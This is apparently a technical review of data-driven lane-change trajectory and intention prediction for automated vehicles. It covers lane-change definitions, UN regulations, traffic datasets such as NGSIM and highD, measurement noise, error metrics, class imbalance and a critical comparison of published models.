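# Data-driven lane-change trajectory prediction for automated vehicles: models, evaluation and safety margins

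## The lane change as a prediction problem

Lane-change trajectory prediction is the task of forecasting the path of a vehicle that is changing lanes from a few seconds of its observed motion. The software that drives an automated vehicle needs new forecasts for every nearby vehicle several times a second, and uses them to choose between braking, staying in its lane and changing lanes. Most current models learn from recordings of real traffic, and researchers score them by the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions. This score alone does not show whether the automated vehicle will drive safely, because a two-metre error across a lane line can put another car in space the planner expected to be free, while the same error along an empty lane is harmless. The central question is how prediction errors affect the safety of the vehicle's decisions.

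Lane changes cause enough crashes to justify the effort of predicting them. *Analysis of Mandatory and Discretionary Lane Change Behaviors for Heavy Trucks* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2017) cites US estimates of 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year, with at least 60,000 injuries.

### The vehicles and the phases

When a car on a motorway closes on a slower lorry and its driver wants to change lanes, the car is the lane changer and the lorry is its old leader. In the adjacent lane, called the target lane, the vehicle ahead of the space the driver wants to enter is the new leader, and the vehicle behind that space is the new follower. The gap is the free length between these two vehicles, and gap acceptance is the driver's judgement that the gap is long enough. Sometimes a vehicle two lanes away also matters because it is heading for the same space.

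A driver decides to change lanes before the vehicle starts to move across, and position recordings do not show that decision. Zhao and colleagues, who studied lorry drivers, could say only that it came a few seconds before the lorry crossed the line, so they measured the gap at the crossing instead. They divided the visible part of the lane change into three stages. The head stage runs from when the vehicle is 10 cm off the centre of its lane until it first touches the line. The crossing stage lasts until the whole vehicle is over the line, and the tail stage ends when the vehicle is within 10 cm of the centre of the new lane.

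Regulators use other start and end points for a lane change. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, defines a lane change procedure that starts when the indicators are switched on and ends when they are switched off. Within this procedure, the "manoeuvre" is only the crossing, which starts when the first front tyre crosses the marking and ends when the rear wheels have fully crossed it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, gives the manoeuvre the same start and end.

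Researchers who label lane changes in recordings need a rule that a computer can apply. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) starts the lane change when the vehicle is at least 0.2 m from the lane centre and then keeps shifting in the same direction for at least half a second. In *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) label the four seconds before and after the crossing as part of the lane change, so a car can be labelled as changing lanes while it is still driving in the middle of its old lane.

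The measured duration of a lane change depends on who measures it and where. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, timed the sideways movement of 2,905 cars and 433 heavy vehicles in drone recordings of German motorways. Cars averaged 7.57 s to the left and 7.79 s to the right, heavy vehicles averaged 8.3 to 8.5 s, and individual lane changes took from 3.56 to 21.6 s. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) gives roughly 5 to 6 s for the US freeway recordings known as NGSIM, but describes picking the start and end from the curve of the path as somewhat arbitrary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, found means of 10.87 and 12.41 s for the two ordinary types of lane change at a congested merging section in Nanjing.

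Prediction models commonly look five seconds ahead. By most of these figures, a forecast that starts when the car begins to drift will end before the car has settled in its new lane. Li and colleagues also report that cars moving left take much less time to reach the line than to settle after crossing it, so the vehicle behind them in the new lane has only the shorter part of the lane change as warning.

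### Why drivers change lanes, and how it goes

Traffic researchers first classify lane changes as mandatory or discretionary. Drivers need mandatory changes to follow a route or leave a lane that ends, but make discretionary ones only to improve their driving conditions, for example by passing a slow lorry.

Mandatory changes tend to be riskier. The usual yardstick is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present velocities. For a faster vehicle behind a slower one,

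$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{\text{distance between them}}{v_{\text{rear}}-v_{\text{front}}}$$

so a new follower 20 m behind and 5 m/s faster has a TTC of 4 s. Zhao and colleagues looked at lorries that moved left with another vehicle at most 50 m behind in the target lane. TTC was under 2 s in 8.9% of the mandatory changes and 1.9% of the discretionary ones. With 135 and 156 cases, that is about twelve events against three, so the ratio is shaky. Chen and colleagues found the same direction in Nanjing, 16% against 9%, with a two-dimensional TTC: they treat the vehicles as rectangles that continue at constant velocity and heading, and take the time until the rectangles first overlap.

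Other labels describe how the lane change goes. In a forced lane change, the lane changer pushes in and the new follower has to make room (Zhao and colleagues use "forced" to mean mandatory). In a failed lane change, which the UN calls "aborted", the vehicle starts to change lanes but returns to its original lane. A cut-in leaves very little distance to the new follower. These labels overlap with the first pair, since a mandatory change can also be a cut-in.

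A predictor has to make its forecast without access to the driver's reason for changing lanes or to the outcome, which depends partly on another driver. In the Nanjing data, the lane changer lost at least one gap before merging in 21.7% of discretionary and 28.6% of mandatory changes. The share was 79.4% where a crash blocked the lane ahead, as one new follower after another closed the gap instead of yielding.

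### Two uses for one forecast

When another car cuts in, an automated vehicle becomes the new follower and must predict that car's path early enough to brake gently. When the automated vehicle changes lanes itself, it needs to predict the paths of its new leader, its new follower and any other vehicle heading for the same gap.

The United Nations regulation on lane keeping systems covers both. The system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if, among other conditions, the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. For its own lane change, the system may start crossing only when the relevant part of the target lane "is expected to remain unoccupied throughout the manoeuvre". This second rule requires the system to predict. The safe-distance rules cover the distances that go with it.

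The consequences of a wrong forecast also differ. If the automated vehicle fails to predict a cut-in, it has to brake late and hard. If it changes lanes itself and predicts that the vehicle behind in the target lane will arrive later than it does, that vehicle has to brake. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports such braking in tests on Interstate 24 near Nashville of commercial cars that change lanes under a driver's supervision. All three cars with enough data on safety margins made lane changes that caused the vehicle behind in the target lane to slow down. One performed a manoeuvre that was rated a hard challenge for that vehicle under the study's model of an attentive driver. UN rules are not binding for these cars in the United States. A road test of this kind also cannot show whether the problem was a poor forecast or a lax rule for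 acting on a good one.

### The task in symbols

In a car built from separate modules, the predictor sits between perception and planning. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals into tracks, which record where each nearby vehicle has been. The predictor extends those tracks into the future, and the planner discards any of its candidate paths that could end in a collision. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers train models on clean, corrected tracks, while the tracks in a moving car are often noisy or incomplete.

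Deo and Trivedi write the task as follows. The input is a history and the output a future,

$$\mathbf{X}=[\mathbf{x}^{(t-t_h)},\dots,\mathbf{x}^{(t)}],\qquad \mathbf{Y}=[\mathbf{y}^{(t+1)},\dots,\mathbf{y}^{(t+t_f)}]$$

where $t$ is the present, $t_h$ the length of the observation window and $t_f$ the prediction horizon. Each $\mathbf{x}$ holds the coordinates, along and across the road, of the target vehicle and its neighbours at one instant. Each $\mathbf{y}$ holds the target's coordinates alone. They use 3 s of history and a 5 s horizon. Chen and colleagues make do with 1 s of history, but give the model speed, acceleration and steering angle as well as position, and forecast at horizons from 1 to 5 s.

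The choice of neighbours can leave out vehicles that matter to a lane change. Deo and Trivedi include vehicles up to 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind, in the target's own lane and the lanes beside it. That range may be enough in dense traffic. On a fast motorway, though, it leaves out a vehicle 60 m behind in the destination lane and closing at 10 m/s, which is six seconds from contact.

A model may return one path, or it may return a probability distribution $P(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})$ over many. The car behind the slow lorry might brake or might pull out, and a multimodal prediction keeps both futures, each with a probability. Deo and Trivedi build theirs from six manoeuvres $m_i$ (keep lane, move left or move right, each with or without braking):

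$$P(\mathbf{Y}\mid\mathbf{X})=\sum_i P(\mathbf{Y}\mid m_i,\mathbf{X})\,P(m_i\mid\mathbf{X})$$

The last factor is the probability of the manoeuvre, and the one before it describes where the vehicle would go if it made that manoeuvre.

### Three measures of error

Write $e_{i,t}$ for the straight-line distance between the predicted and the true position of vehicle $i$, at time step $t$ of the forecast. With $n$ vehicles and $T$ steps, the three common measures are

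$$\mathrm{RMSE}_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{i,t}^2},\qquad \mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_{i,t},\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{i,T}$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is calculated at one prediction horizon and gives large errors extra weight. For example, errors of 1 m and 7 m give an RMSE of 5 m, although their mean is 4 m. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean error over the whole forecast, so a single vehicle with errors of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0 m at successive seconds has an ADE of 1.4 m. Final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last step, here 3.0 m. All three metrics weight longitudinal and lateral errors equally.

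### The constant-velocity forecast

The simplest predictor assumes that a vehicle will keep its present velocity:

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}}(t)=\mathbf{p}_0+\mathbf{v}_0t$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_0$ are the current position and velocity. If the measured velocity is off by $\delta v$, the predicted position is off by $\delta v\,t$. Including acceleration can make the forecast worse, because an acceleration error of $\delta a$ shifts the predicted position by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta a\,t^2$. After five seconds, a velocity error of 0.5 m/s produces a position error of 2.5 m, while an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² produces one of 6.25 m. For this reason *SANDO* (2026), a planning system for surroundings with unknown moving obstacles, estimates acceleration while tracking an obstacle but leaves it out of the forecast.

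Opinions differ on how long the assumption holds. *A Review of Tracking, Prediction and Decision Making Methods for Autonomous Driving* (2019) limits such physics-based models to less than a second or so. *MixNet* (2022), on prediction in autonomous racing, puts the limit at about two seconds, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds them acceptable for short horizons with little uncertainty. On the NGSIM recordings, Deo and Trivedi measured an RMSE of 0.73 m at 1 s, 1.78 m at 2 s and 6.68 m at 5 s. The error grows about ninefold from 1 s to 5 s. A fixed error in measured velocity would make it grow only fivefold, so much of the rest presumably comes from drivers who speed up, brake or steer.

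The start of a lane change is close to the worst case for a constant-velocity forecast. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide takes 7.5 s to change lanes on a road with 3.5 m lanes. Its sideways speed rises and falls like half a sine wave, which is close to what Mattas and colleagues saw in assisted lane changes. After half a second, the car has shifted 4 cm and is moving sideways at 0.15 m/s. For five seconds later, the forecast puts the car 0.80 m from the centre of its old lane, with its side still 5 cm short of the line. The car will actually be 2.92 m from that centre and entirely in the target lane. Halfway through the lane change, a five-second forecast overshoots. It puts the car's centre beyond the far edge of the target lane, when the car is about to straighten up.

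Both errors are about 2 m, well below the 6.68 m that Deo and Trivedi report for ordinary traffic, where most of the error probably lies along the road. But the first error means that the model predicts a lane will be free when it will be occupied.

Such manoeuvres are also harder to predict in measured data, though the difference is less dramatic. In *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018), a baseline that mixes constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turning had a mean absolute error at 5 s of 2.36 m over all vehicles and 2.90 m in overtakes and cut-ins. At 1 s the errors were almost equal, at 0.25 m and 0.29 m. The overtakes and cut-ins included only 52 vehicle tracks, and the averages include moments when the manoeuvre was well under way and easier to extrapolate.

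Time-to-collision (TTC) has the same limitation because it also assumes constant velocity. If a driver has decided to pull out but the car has not yet moved sideways, two-dimensional TTC shows no conflict.

### Learning from recordings

To do better, a model has to detect the signs that come before the sideways movement, such as a car closing on a lorry with an open gap in the next lane. Nobody can list all of these signs, so researchers use a neural network to find them. A neural network is a long formula containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its predictions are useless when the weights are random.

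Training adjusts the network's weights. A researcher cuts a recording into pieces, for example eight seconds long, feeds the first three seconds of each to the network and compares its forecast with the other five. The recording contains the right answer, so nobody has to enter it by hand. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into one number, such as the squared distance between the predicted and true paths. The training program then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes those changes. It repeats this with the next pieces, and after many rounds the forecasts start to resemble real traffic.

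A network with that many weights can also come close to memorising its examples. Researchers therefore divide the recordings into a training set, used to set the weights, and a test set, used only to measure the network's error. Deo and Trivedi kept a quarter of the trajectories for testing, and Chen and colleagues kept 30% of the lane changes. Chen and colleagues divided the lane changes between the two sets before slicing each one into overlapping pieces that start half a second apart. If they had sliced first and then divided the pieces at random, the test set would have contained many near-copies of training examples, and the test would have understated the network's error on new lane changes.

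Even a clean test set comes from the same road as the training set, with the same lanes and much the same drivers. Chen and colleagues had to collect drone data from a second road in Nanjing and another in Chongqing to test how well their model worked elsewhere.

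## Trajectory recordings and how lane changes are extracted from them

Researchers train and test models on recorded paths as if they were exact, so recording errors affect both what a model learns and how it scores. They record motorway traffic with fixed cameras, drones or the sensors of a moving car. Wire loops buried in the lanes measure each vehicle at only one point, so they can't record its path. In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting simulated such loops using the US NGSIM recordings. In free-flowing traffic, the share of times to collision below 5 s estimated from the loops was only about half the true share.

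### Fixed cameras, drones and vehicle sensors

The NGSIM recordings used here date from 2005. The US Department of Transportation put seven cameras on a 97 m building beside Interstate 80 near San Francisco, and eight on a 154 m building beside US-101 in Los Angeles. The cameras had to point at a slant to cover 500 to 640 m of road, so vehicles could block one another from view. Software also had to join the views from the separate cameras.

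Lower cameras cover less of the road. *LoRFT* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary surveillance cameras on Chinese expressways, where distant vehicles blur and tracking software loses them while a person could still follow them from frame to frame. In *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020), a car entering the motorway was fully in view of a roadside camera and radar only from about 135 m to 35 m away. At 120 km/h a car covers that 100 m in three seconds, which is enough for an observation window but leaves no recorded trajectory after it to predict.

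A drone films traffic from above, so vehicles do not hide each other and drivers rarely notice it. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) flew one beside motorways near Cologne. A neural network marked the pixels belonging to vehicles, and a tracking program linked the marks from frame to frame. The camera covered about 420 m of road, and vehicles stayed in view for a median of 13.6 s.

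Several drones together can follow a vehicle for longer than one can. In *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset*, Han, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 16 drones in Nanjing and joined their views into tracks of up to 4.5 km. Each flight recorded 12 to 18 minutes of traffic before a battery change. Bridges hid parts of the road, and the team filled those stretches with calculated motion, so a model trained on them partly learns the team's assumptions about driving. The I-24 MOTION system near Nashville covers 6.75 km with 276 roadside cameras, but Han, Ji and colleagues note that its tracks are not continuous.

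Recordings from sensors on a car are the closest to the data an automated vehicle has to work with. However, they lose any vehicle that is out of range or hidden behind another, and the hidden vehicle may be the new follower. The best-known collection is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. It consists of 20-second clips, which Waymo cuts into 9-second pieces with one second of history and eight of future. *LSTM-based lane change prediction using Waymo open motion dataset* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,503 complete tracks and 1,477 lane changes in one of the dataset's files. That is 0.27 lane changes per track in nine seconds, compared with 0.10 per vehicle in highD. The rate is high enough to suggest that matching vehicles to map lanes also counted some movements at junctions as lane changes.

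### How the main recordings compare

The highD recordings total 16.5 hours and cover about 110,500 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving. The exiD dataset, from the same family of German drone recordings, covers motorway entries and exits. Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)* lists 92 recordings with more than 16 hours of video, and *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) reports roughly 69,000 trajectories for exiD.

| Recording | Place | Road in view | Positions per second | Position error | Lane changes |
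|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Two motorways in California | 500–640 m | 10 | Uneven; some boxes miss the vehicle | About 4,100 |
| highD | Six sites near Cologne | About 420 m | 25 | Typically below 10 cm | Over 11,000, of which about 5,600 complete |
| exiD | Seven German entries and exits | About 420 m | 25 | – | More than highD |
| Waymo Open Motion | Several US cities | Range of the car's sensors | 10 | None published | 1,477 in one file of 150 |

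The NGSIM count is 9,206 vehicles multiplied by the 0.45 lane changes per vehicle that Krajewski and colleagues report. The 10 cm figure for highD comes from *A Driving-Preference-Aware Framework for Vehicle Lane Change Prediction* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Krajewski and colleagues measured a mean error below 3 cm in each direction by comparing the software's output with labels that people had drawn on the same images, so their test could not detect distortion in the images themselves.

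Errors along the road are often larger than errors across it. In a newer dataset, *Beyond Lanes* (2026), the mean error was 22.5 cm along the road and 4.8 cm across it. The smaller error across the road helps with detecting lane changes, but less with measuring the gap between two vehicles, which combines the errors of both. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked their own helicopter recordings from Phoenix against positions read by hand from the video. The error in distance travelled along the road had a standard deviation of 1.08 m. For the spacing between two vehicles, they calculated a standard deviation of 1.52 m, assuming the two errors are independent.

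### Measurement errors in NGSIM

NGSIM has many documented faults. Krajewski and colleagues found bounding boxes that contained almost only road surface, and errors that cluster where one camera's view passes to the next. Sometimes the data place two cars driving side by side in the same lane, so an overtaking manoeuvre looks like a collision. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares the tracks with the original I-80 video and shows that they drift off the vehicles, with problems at almost every wave of braking. In one case, a vehicle's ID changed to another vehicle's as it moved from lane 5 to lane 4, an error that corrupts the manoeuvre a lane-change model has to learn.

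The speeds and accelerations are worse. In the earliest NGSIM set, Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of the accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² in magnitude. One driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later sets, about 10% of accelerations exceeded that limit, and speeds bunched around values about 0.7 m/s apart. The researchers suspect that earlier data processing caused the bunching.

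Other researchers have released smoothed versions of NGSIM, but smoothing cannot recover the path of a vehicle that the software tracked wrongly. Some studies still use the raw data. In *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones*, Laughter (2026) deliberately trained a model on raw NGSIM data before adapting it to a Chinese merging section, and attributed the loss of performance to NGSIM's measurement errors. The change of road could also explain some of that loss.

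### How position noise becomes false speed

The NGSIM and highD files list speeds and accelerations as well as positions, but a camera measures only position, so the other two have to come from how the position changes between frames. Suppose each position has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, independent of the error in other frames, and frames are $\Delta t$ apart. If speed comes from the frames just before and after the present one, and acceleration from those two and the present one, their errors are

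$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta t},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2}$$

At ten frames a second, a position error of 10 cm gives a speed error of 0.7 m/s and an acceleration error of 24 m/s², about two and a half times gravity. A higher frame rate makes this worse. At 25 frames a second, a position error of only 3 cm gives an acceleration error of 46 m/s². Real tracking errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the actual noise is lower than these figures.

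Even so, the noise can hide a lane change. The car in the earlier example, which takes 7.5 s to move 3.5 m sideways, never exceeds a sideways speed of 0.73 m/s. At ten frames a second, a sideways position error of 10 cm would produce speed noise as large as the car's actual sideways speed.

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values near it in time. Thiemann and colleagues give a value $\tau$ seconds away the weight $e^{-|\tau|/T}$, with $T$ set to 0.5 s for position, 1 s for speed and 4 s for acceleration. They calculate speed and acceleration before smoothing, because smoothing positions first would make a steadily accelerating vehicle appear slightly ahead of its true position. This offset would fade near the ends of a track, where the averaging window has to shrink, and create a false change in speed. Too much smoothing of position also makes lane changes look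 longer by spreading the sideways movement over more time.

An average centred on the current frame takes almost half its weight from later frames, which a car on the road does not have. The highD smoother also uses all detections of a vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues describe Waymo's processing as combining past and future frames. When a model receives such a track as history, the last observed position already slightly reflects what the vehicle does next, so the test is somewhat easier than the same task on the road.

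### From a track to a labelled lane change

The first step in extracting lane changes is to convert positions from pixels to metres. Han and colleagues set the scale from painted lane dashes, which are 6 m long. On a bend, a car that stays in its lane still moves sideways relative to fixed axes, so they also record how far each vehicle has travelled along the lane's centreline and how far it is to one side of that line.

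A poor choice of coordinates can make a model less accurate. In the Waymo file that Fu and colleagues used, map coordinates ranged from about −33,000 to +40,000. Adding them to a model that already had speed and heading cut its test accuracy from 79% to 64%. A common remedy is to measure positions from the vehicle's last observed location.

The next step is to find each moment when a vehicle's lane number changes. Some of these crossings are false, because the tracker briefly puts a vehicle over the line and then back. Thiemann and colleagues therefore discarded every crossing within 5 s of another. This rule also removes abandoned lane changes and quick crossings of two lanes, both of which matter for planning.

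Researchers then have to choose when each lane change starts and ends. Deo and Trivedi use a fixed four seconds on either side of the crossing, which is simple, but lane changes vary too much in length for one period to fit them all. Li and colleagues timed lane changes lasting from 3.56 s to 21.6 s. If the crossing falls halfway through, the fixed period would label over two seconds of ordinary driving before the shortest as lane changing, and almost seven seconds of sideways movement at the start of the longest as lane keeping.

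The alternative is to detect the start of a lane change from the vehicle's movement. Thiemann and colleagues measure how long the vehicle's body overlaps the line, which averaged 4.01 s with a standard deviation of 2.31 s. Lyu and colleagues object to fixed periods and start the lane change when the vehicle's centre is half a vehicle width from the centre of its lane.

These rules give very different starting points for the same manoeuvre. The table applies them to the same 1.8 m wide example car. The last column shows how far off sideways a constant-velocity forecast made at the labelled start would be after five seconds.

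| Rule for the start | Time before crossing | Distance from lane centre | Sideways error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period of 4 s | 4.0 s | 0 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.2 m from lane centre, still moving | 2.6 s | 0.20 m | 1.3 m |
| Body touches the line | 1.3 s | 0.85 m | 0.5 m |
| Half a vehicle width from lane centre | 1.2 s | 0.90 m | 0.6 m |

Changing only the definition of when a lane change starts cuts the simplest predictor's error from 2.5 m to about half a metre. At the fixed-period start, the car has not yet moved sideways, so a model must infer the driver's intention from the surrounding traffic, whereas at the half-width start the car is already 5 cm over the line.

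Lyu and colleagues feed their model the two seconds before that point, which they describe as the early stage of the decision. For the example car, those two seconds contain nearly all of the drift towards the line. The model's F1 score of 0.97, which combines the share of lane changes found with the share of alarms that were correct, therefore reflects its ability to recognise a lane change under way more than its ability to foresee one.

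Finally, researchers cut each track into overlapping windows. With 3 s of history and 5 s of future, a vehicle that stays in view for 13.6 s at 25 frames a second yields 141 windows if a new window starts at every possible frame. Because the view is short, quick lane changes are more likely to be recorded in full. A 7.5 s lane change fits into the 13.6 s if it starts in the first 6.1 s, while a 12 s one has to start in the first 1.6 s. This probably helps explain why only about half of highD's lane changes are complete, and suggests that slow ones are under-represented among them.

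### Class imbalance

The highD dataset contains 5,600 complete lane changes, or one for every 20 vehicles. At 8 s each, they take up 2.8% of the 447 hours that all the vehicles drove in total. Including incomplete lane changes raises the share to 5.5% at most. A program that always predicted lane keeping would therefore be right at least 94% of the time, but it would never detect a lane change.

The share of samples that are lane changes depends on the road and on how far ahead the model has to predict. In *From Observation to Prediction*, Abouras and Elias (2026) found that lane changes made up 0.9% of samples from the German drone dataset highD for a 1 s horizon and 3.4% for 4 s. In exiD, the other German drone dataset, they made up 3.6% and 11.6%.

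Researchers often balance the classes because a model trained on unbalanced data favours lane keeping. Fu and colleagues raised the ratio of lane-keeping samples to lane-change samples to as high as ten to one. As the ratio rose, their model identified a smaller share of the lane changes, even though its overall accuracy improved.

Balancing the test data as well overstates how often a model's alarms are correct. On balanced highD test data, one of Abouras and Elias's models detected 93% of lane changes at a 4 s horizon, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Those results imply a false alarm in 4.3% of lane-keeping samples. With lane changes at their original share of 3.4% of samples, only about 43% of the same model's alarms would be correct, so an automated vehicle that braked at every alarm would usually brake unnecessarily.

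### What the recordings lack

Public recordings contain close calls but very few crashes. In highD, the close calls come mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes, and Krajewski and colleagues extracted only 850 cut-ins from the right. The Nanjing drones recorded a rear-end collision, after which following drivers changed lanes early to avoid the blocked section. Few researchers have collected such behaviour on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of lane changes after crashes.

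Drones also need calm weather and daylight. Krajewski and colleagues flew only on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm, and Han and colleagues recorded on two sunny mornings. Cars can record at night and in rain, but darkness and bad weather degrade their data. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues note in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) that low light, rain, fog and glare impair cameras, and that fog limits lidar. Radar works better in bad weather but has lower resolution.

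The recordings also cover a narrow range of roads. In *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, Wang and Gao (2025) point out that 37 of the 60 highD recordings come from one site. The recorded stretch of road is short, so a driver's reason for changing lanes may lie out of view upstream or downstream. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that highD contains mostly fast traffic. NGSIM lacks fast traffic, with no vehicle averaging more than 75 km/h. Road layout makes a large difference to prediction accuracy. At a 4 s horizon, Abouras and Elias's network was 95% accurate on plain motorway and 77% at entries and exits.

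The recordings are weakest on how people respond to automated vehicles. NGSIM and highD show human drivers reacting to one another. Waymo's data include automated cars, but Zhang and colleagues note that the driving predates 2021 and that smoothing can hide abrupt braking. Compared with their own 2023 footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix, the Waymo data had too few short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and too few sudden decelerations. The two datasets differ in city, year and measuring method, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A planner that relied on the Waymo data alone could still underestimate how closely vehicles follow and how hard they brake.

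## Predicting whether a driver will change lanes or accept a gap

Many prediction systems first estimate which manoeuvre a driver will make, then forecast a path. In Deo and Trivedi's formula, this estimate is the factor $P(m_i\mid\mathbf{X})$, the probability of each manoeuvre given the recent motion. If the model selects the wrong manoeuvre, the predicted path can end up in the wrong lane, even if the model predicts speed well.

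### Left, right or keep lane

Many researchers predict only whether a driver will change lanes, while others use three classes: left, right and keep lane. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, define the class at time $t$ by what happens over the next $h$ seconds:

$$I_t=\begin{cases}L & \text{if the vehicle changes lanes to the left between } t \text{ and } t+h\\ R & \text{if it changes lanes to the right in that time}\\ K & \text{if it does neither}\end{cases}$$

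The model takes inputs describing the vehicle and its neighbours and returns a probability for each class. Kılınç and colleagues start with 28 numbers from highD. These are the vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road and, for each of eight neighbouring positions, a distance, a relative speed and a flag for whether a vehicle is there. Their most accurate models used only 16, leaving out the flags and the data on the two vehicles alongside. The vehicle's own motion mattered most, but data on the neighbours became more useful as the prediction horizon grew.

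In Kılınç and colleagues' data, an empty position appears as a vehicle 250 m away at the same speed. If software fills in that default when a sensor loses a car on a real road, the model treats the car's position as empty. Repeating the car's last known values instead gave the best accuracy at every simulated dropout rate, though the dropouts averaged only one second.

The horizon $h$ can be either a set time before the lane change or an interval within which the vehicle may change lanes. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) tests its model at set times and reports separate scores for each anticipation time. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, prefer the interval because a network trained on moments exactly 3 s before a crossing may fail at 2 s or 4 s.

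A high interval score is easier to achieve, though, because the interval includes lane changes that are almost under way. The earlier example car, which needs 7.5 s to change lanes, has drifted 9 cm three seconds before its centre crosses the line and 45 cm two seconds before. One second before, its side is already 19 cm over the line. The cutoff can also make a correct early warning count as a false alarm. With a 3 s limit, for example, a car that crosses after 3.1 s counts as keeping its lane.

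### F1 and the hybrid model

Because lane changes are rare, F1 is a better score for this task than accuracy. With precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of lane changes found), it is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. A program that always predicts lane keeping has a macro-F1 of only 0.33 on highD, despite its high accuracy.

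*Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a bidirectional LSTM with boosted decision trees. The LSTM, a recurrent network, reads the observation window forwards and backwards and condenses it into a short list of numbers. The trees take these numbers as input, along with more than 240 hand-designed features, including time to collision. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sideways speed exceeds some value. Boosting adds many small trees in turn, each fitted to the errors that remain.

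Some of those features are odd. The "safe gap" flag requires a distance more than two standard deviations above the average distance at lane changes, which is at least 150 m by the paper's figures. Another feature divides distance by the absolute speed difference, so it gives the same value whether a car is closing in or pulling away.

The team trained on four highD sites and tested on the other two, then trained on four exiD sites and tested on the other three. This is a harder test than a random split because the test roads do not appear in the training data. However, the team also chose the length of the observation window by its score on the held-out sites, so the test is not entirely independent.

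| Macro-F1 | highD, 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | exiD, 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.835 | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
| Trees alone, as in the paper's introduction | 0.936 | 0.871 | 0.782 | 0.900 | 0.808 | 0.713 |
| Trees alone, as in the paper's results | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.876 | 0.900 | 0.834 | 0.782 |
| LSTM alone, as in the paper's results | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.843 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.688 |

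The paper gives two sets of scores for the trees alone. The hybrid beats the first set in every comparison, but it beats the second only at 1 s. The second set matches the scores that Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier paper, from September 2025 and with almost the same title, which used trees with about 100 features and the same split between sites. The hybrid's advantage at 2 and 3 s is therefore doubtful, and the trees alone have the best 3 s scores on this split.

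Macro-F1 also overstates how well all of these models predict lane changes, because a third of the score comes from the easy lane-keeping class. If the hybrid recognised lane keeping as well as the trees alone did, its average F1 for left and right changes fell from 0.93 at 1 s to 0.75 at 3 s on highD, and from 0.89 to 0.68 on exiD. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.75 means the model misses a quarter of lane changes and a quarter of its lane-change predictions are wrong.

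The drop in F1 between 1 s and 3 s understates how much prediction worsens with horizon, because lane changes make up a larger share of the samples at 3 s, which by itself should raise precision. Likewise, the lower scores on the exiD ramps understate the difference from highD, because lane changes are far more common on the ramps.

### Losing the direction on ramps

On ramps, models also confuse left and right lane changes. At a 3 s horizon on exiD, the trees alone were 81% accurate, with an F1 of 0.93 for lane keeping and about 0.71 for each direction. These figures imply that at least a third of the errors swap left and right. Abouras and Elias measured this confusion more directly with a second network that classified only the direction of known lane changes. At a 4 s horizon, its accuracy was 99.5% on plain motorway and 82% at entries and exits.

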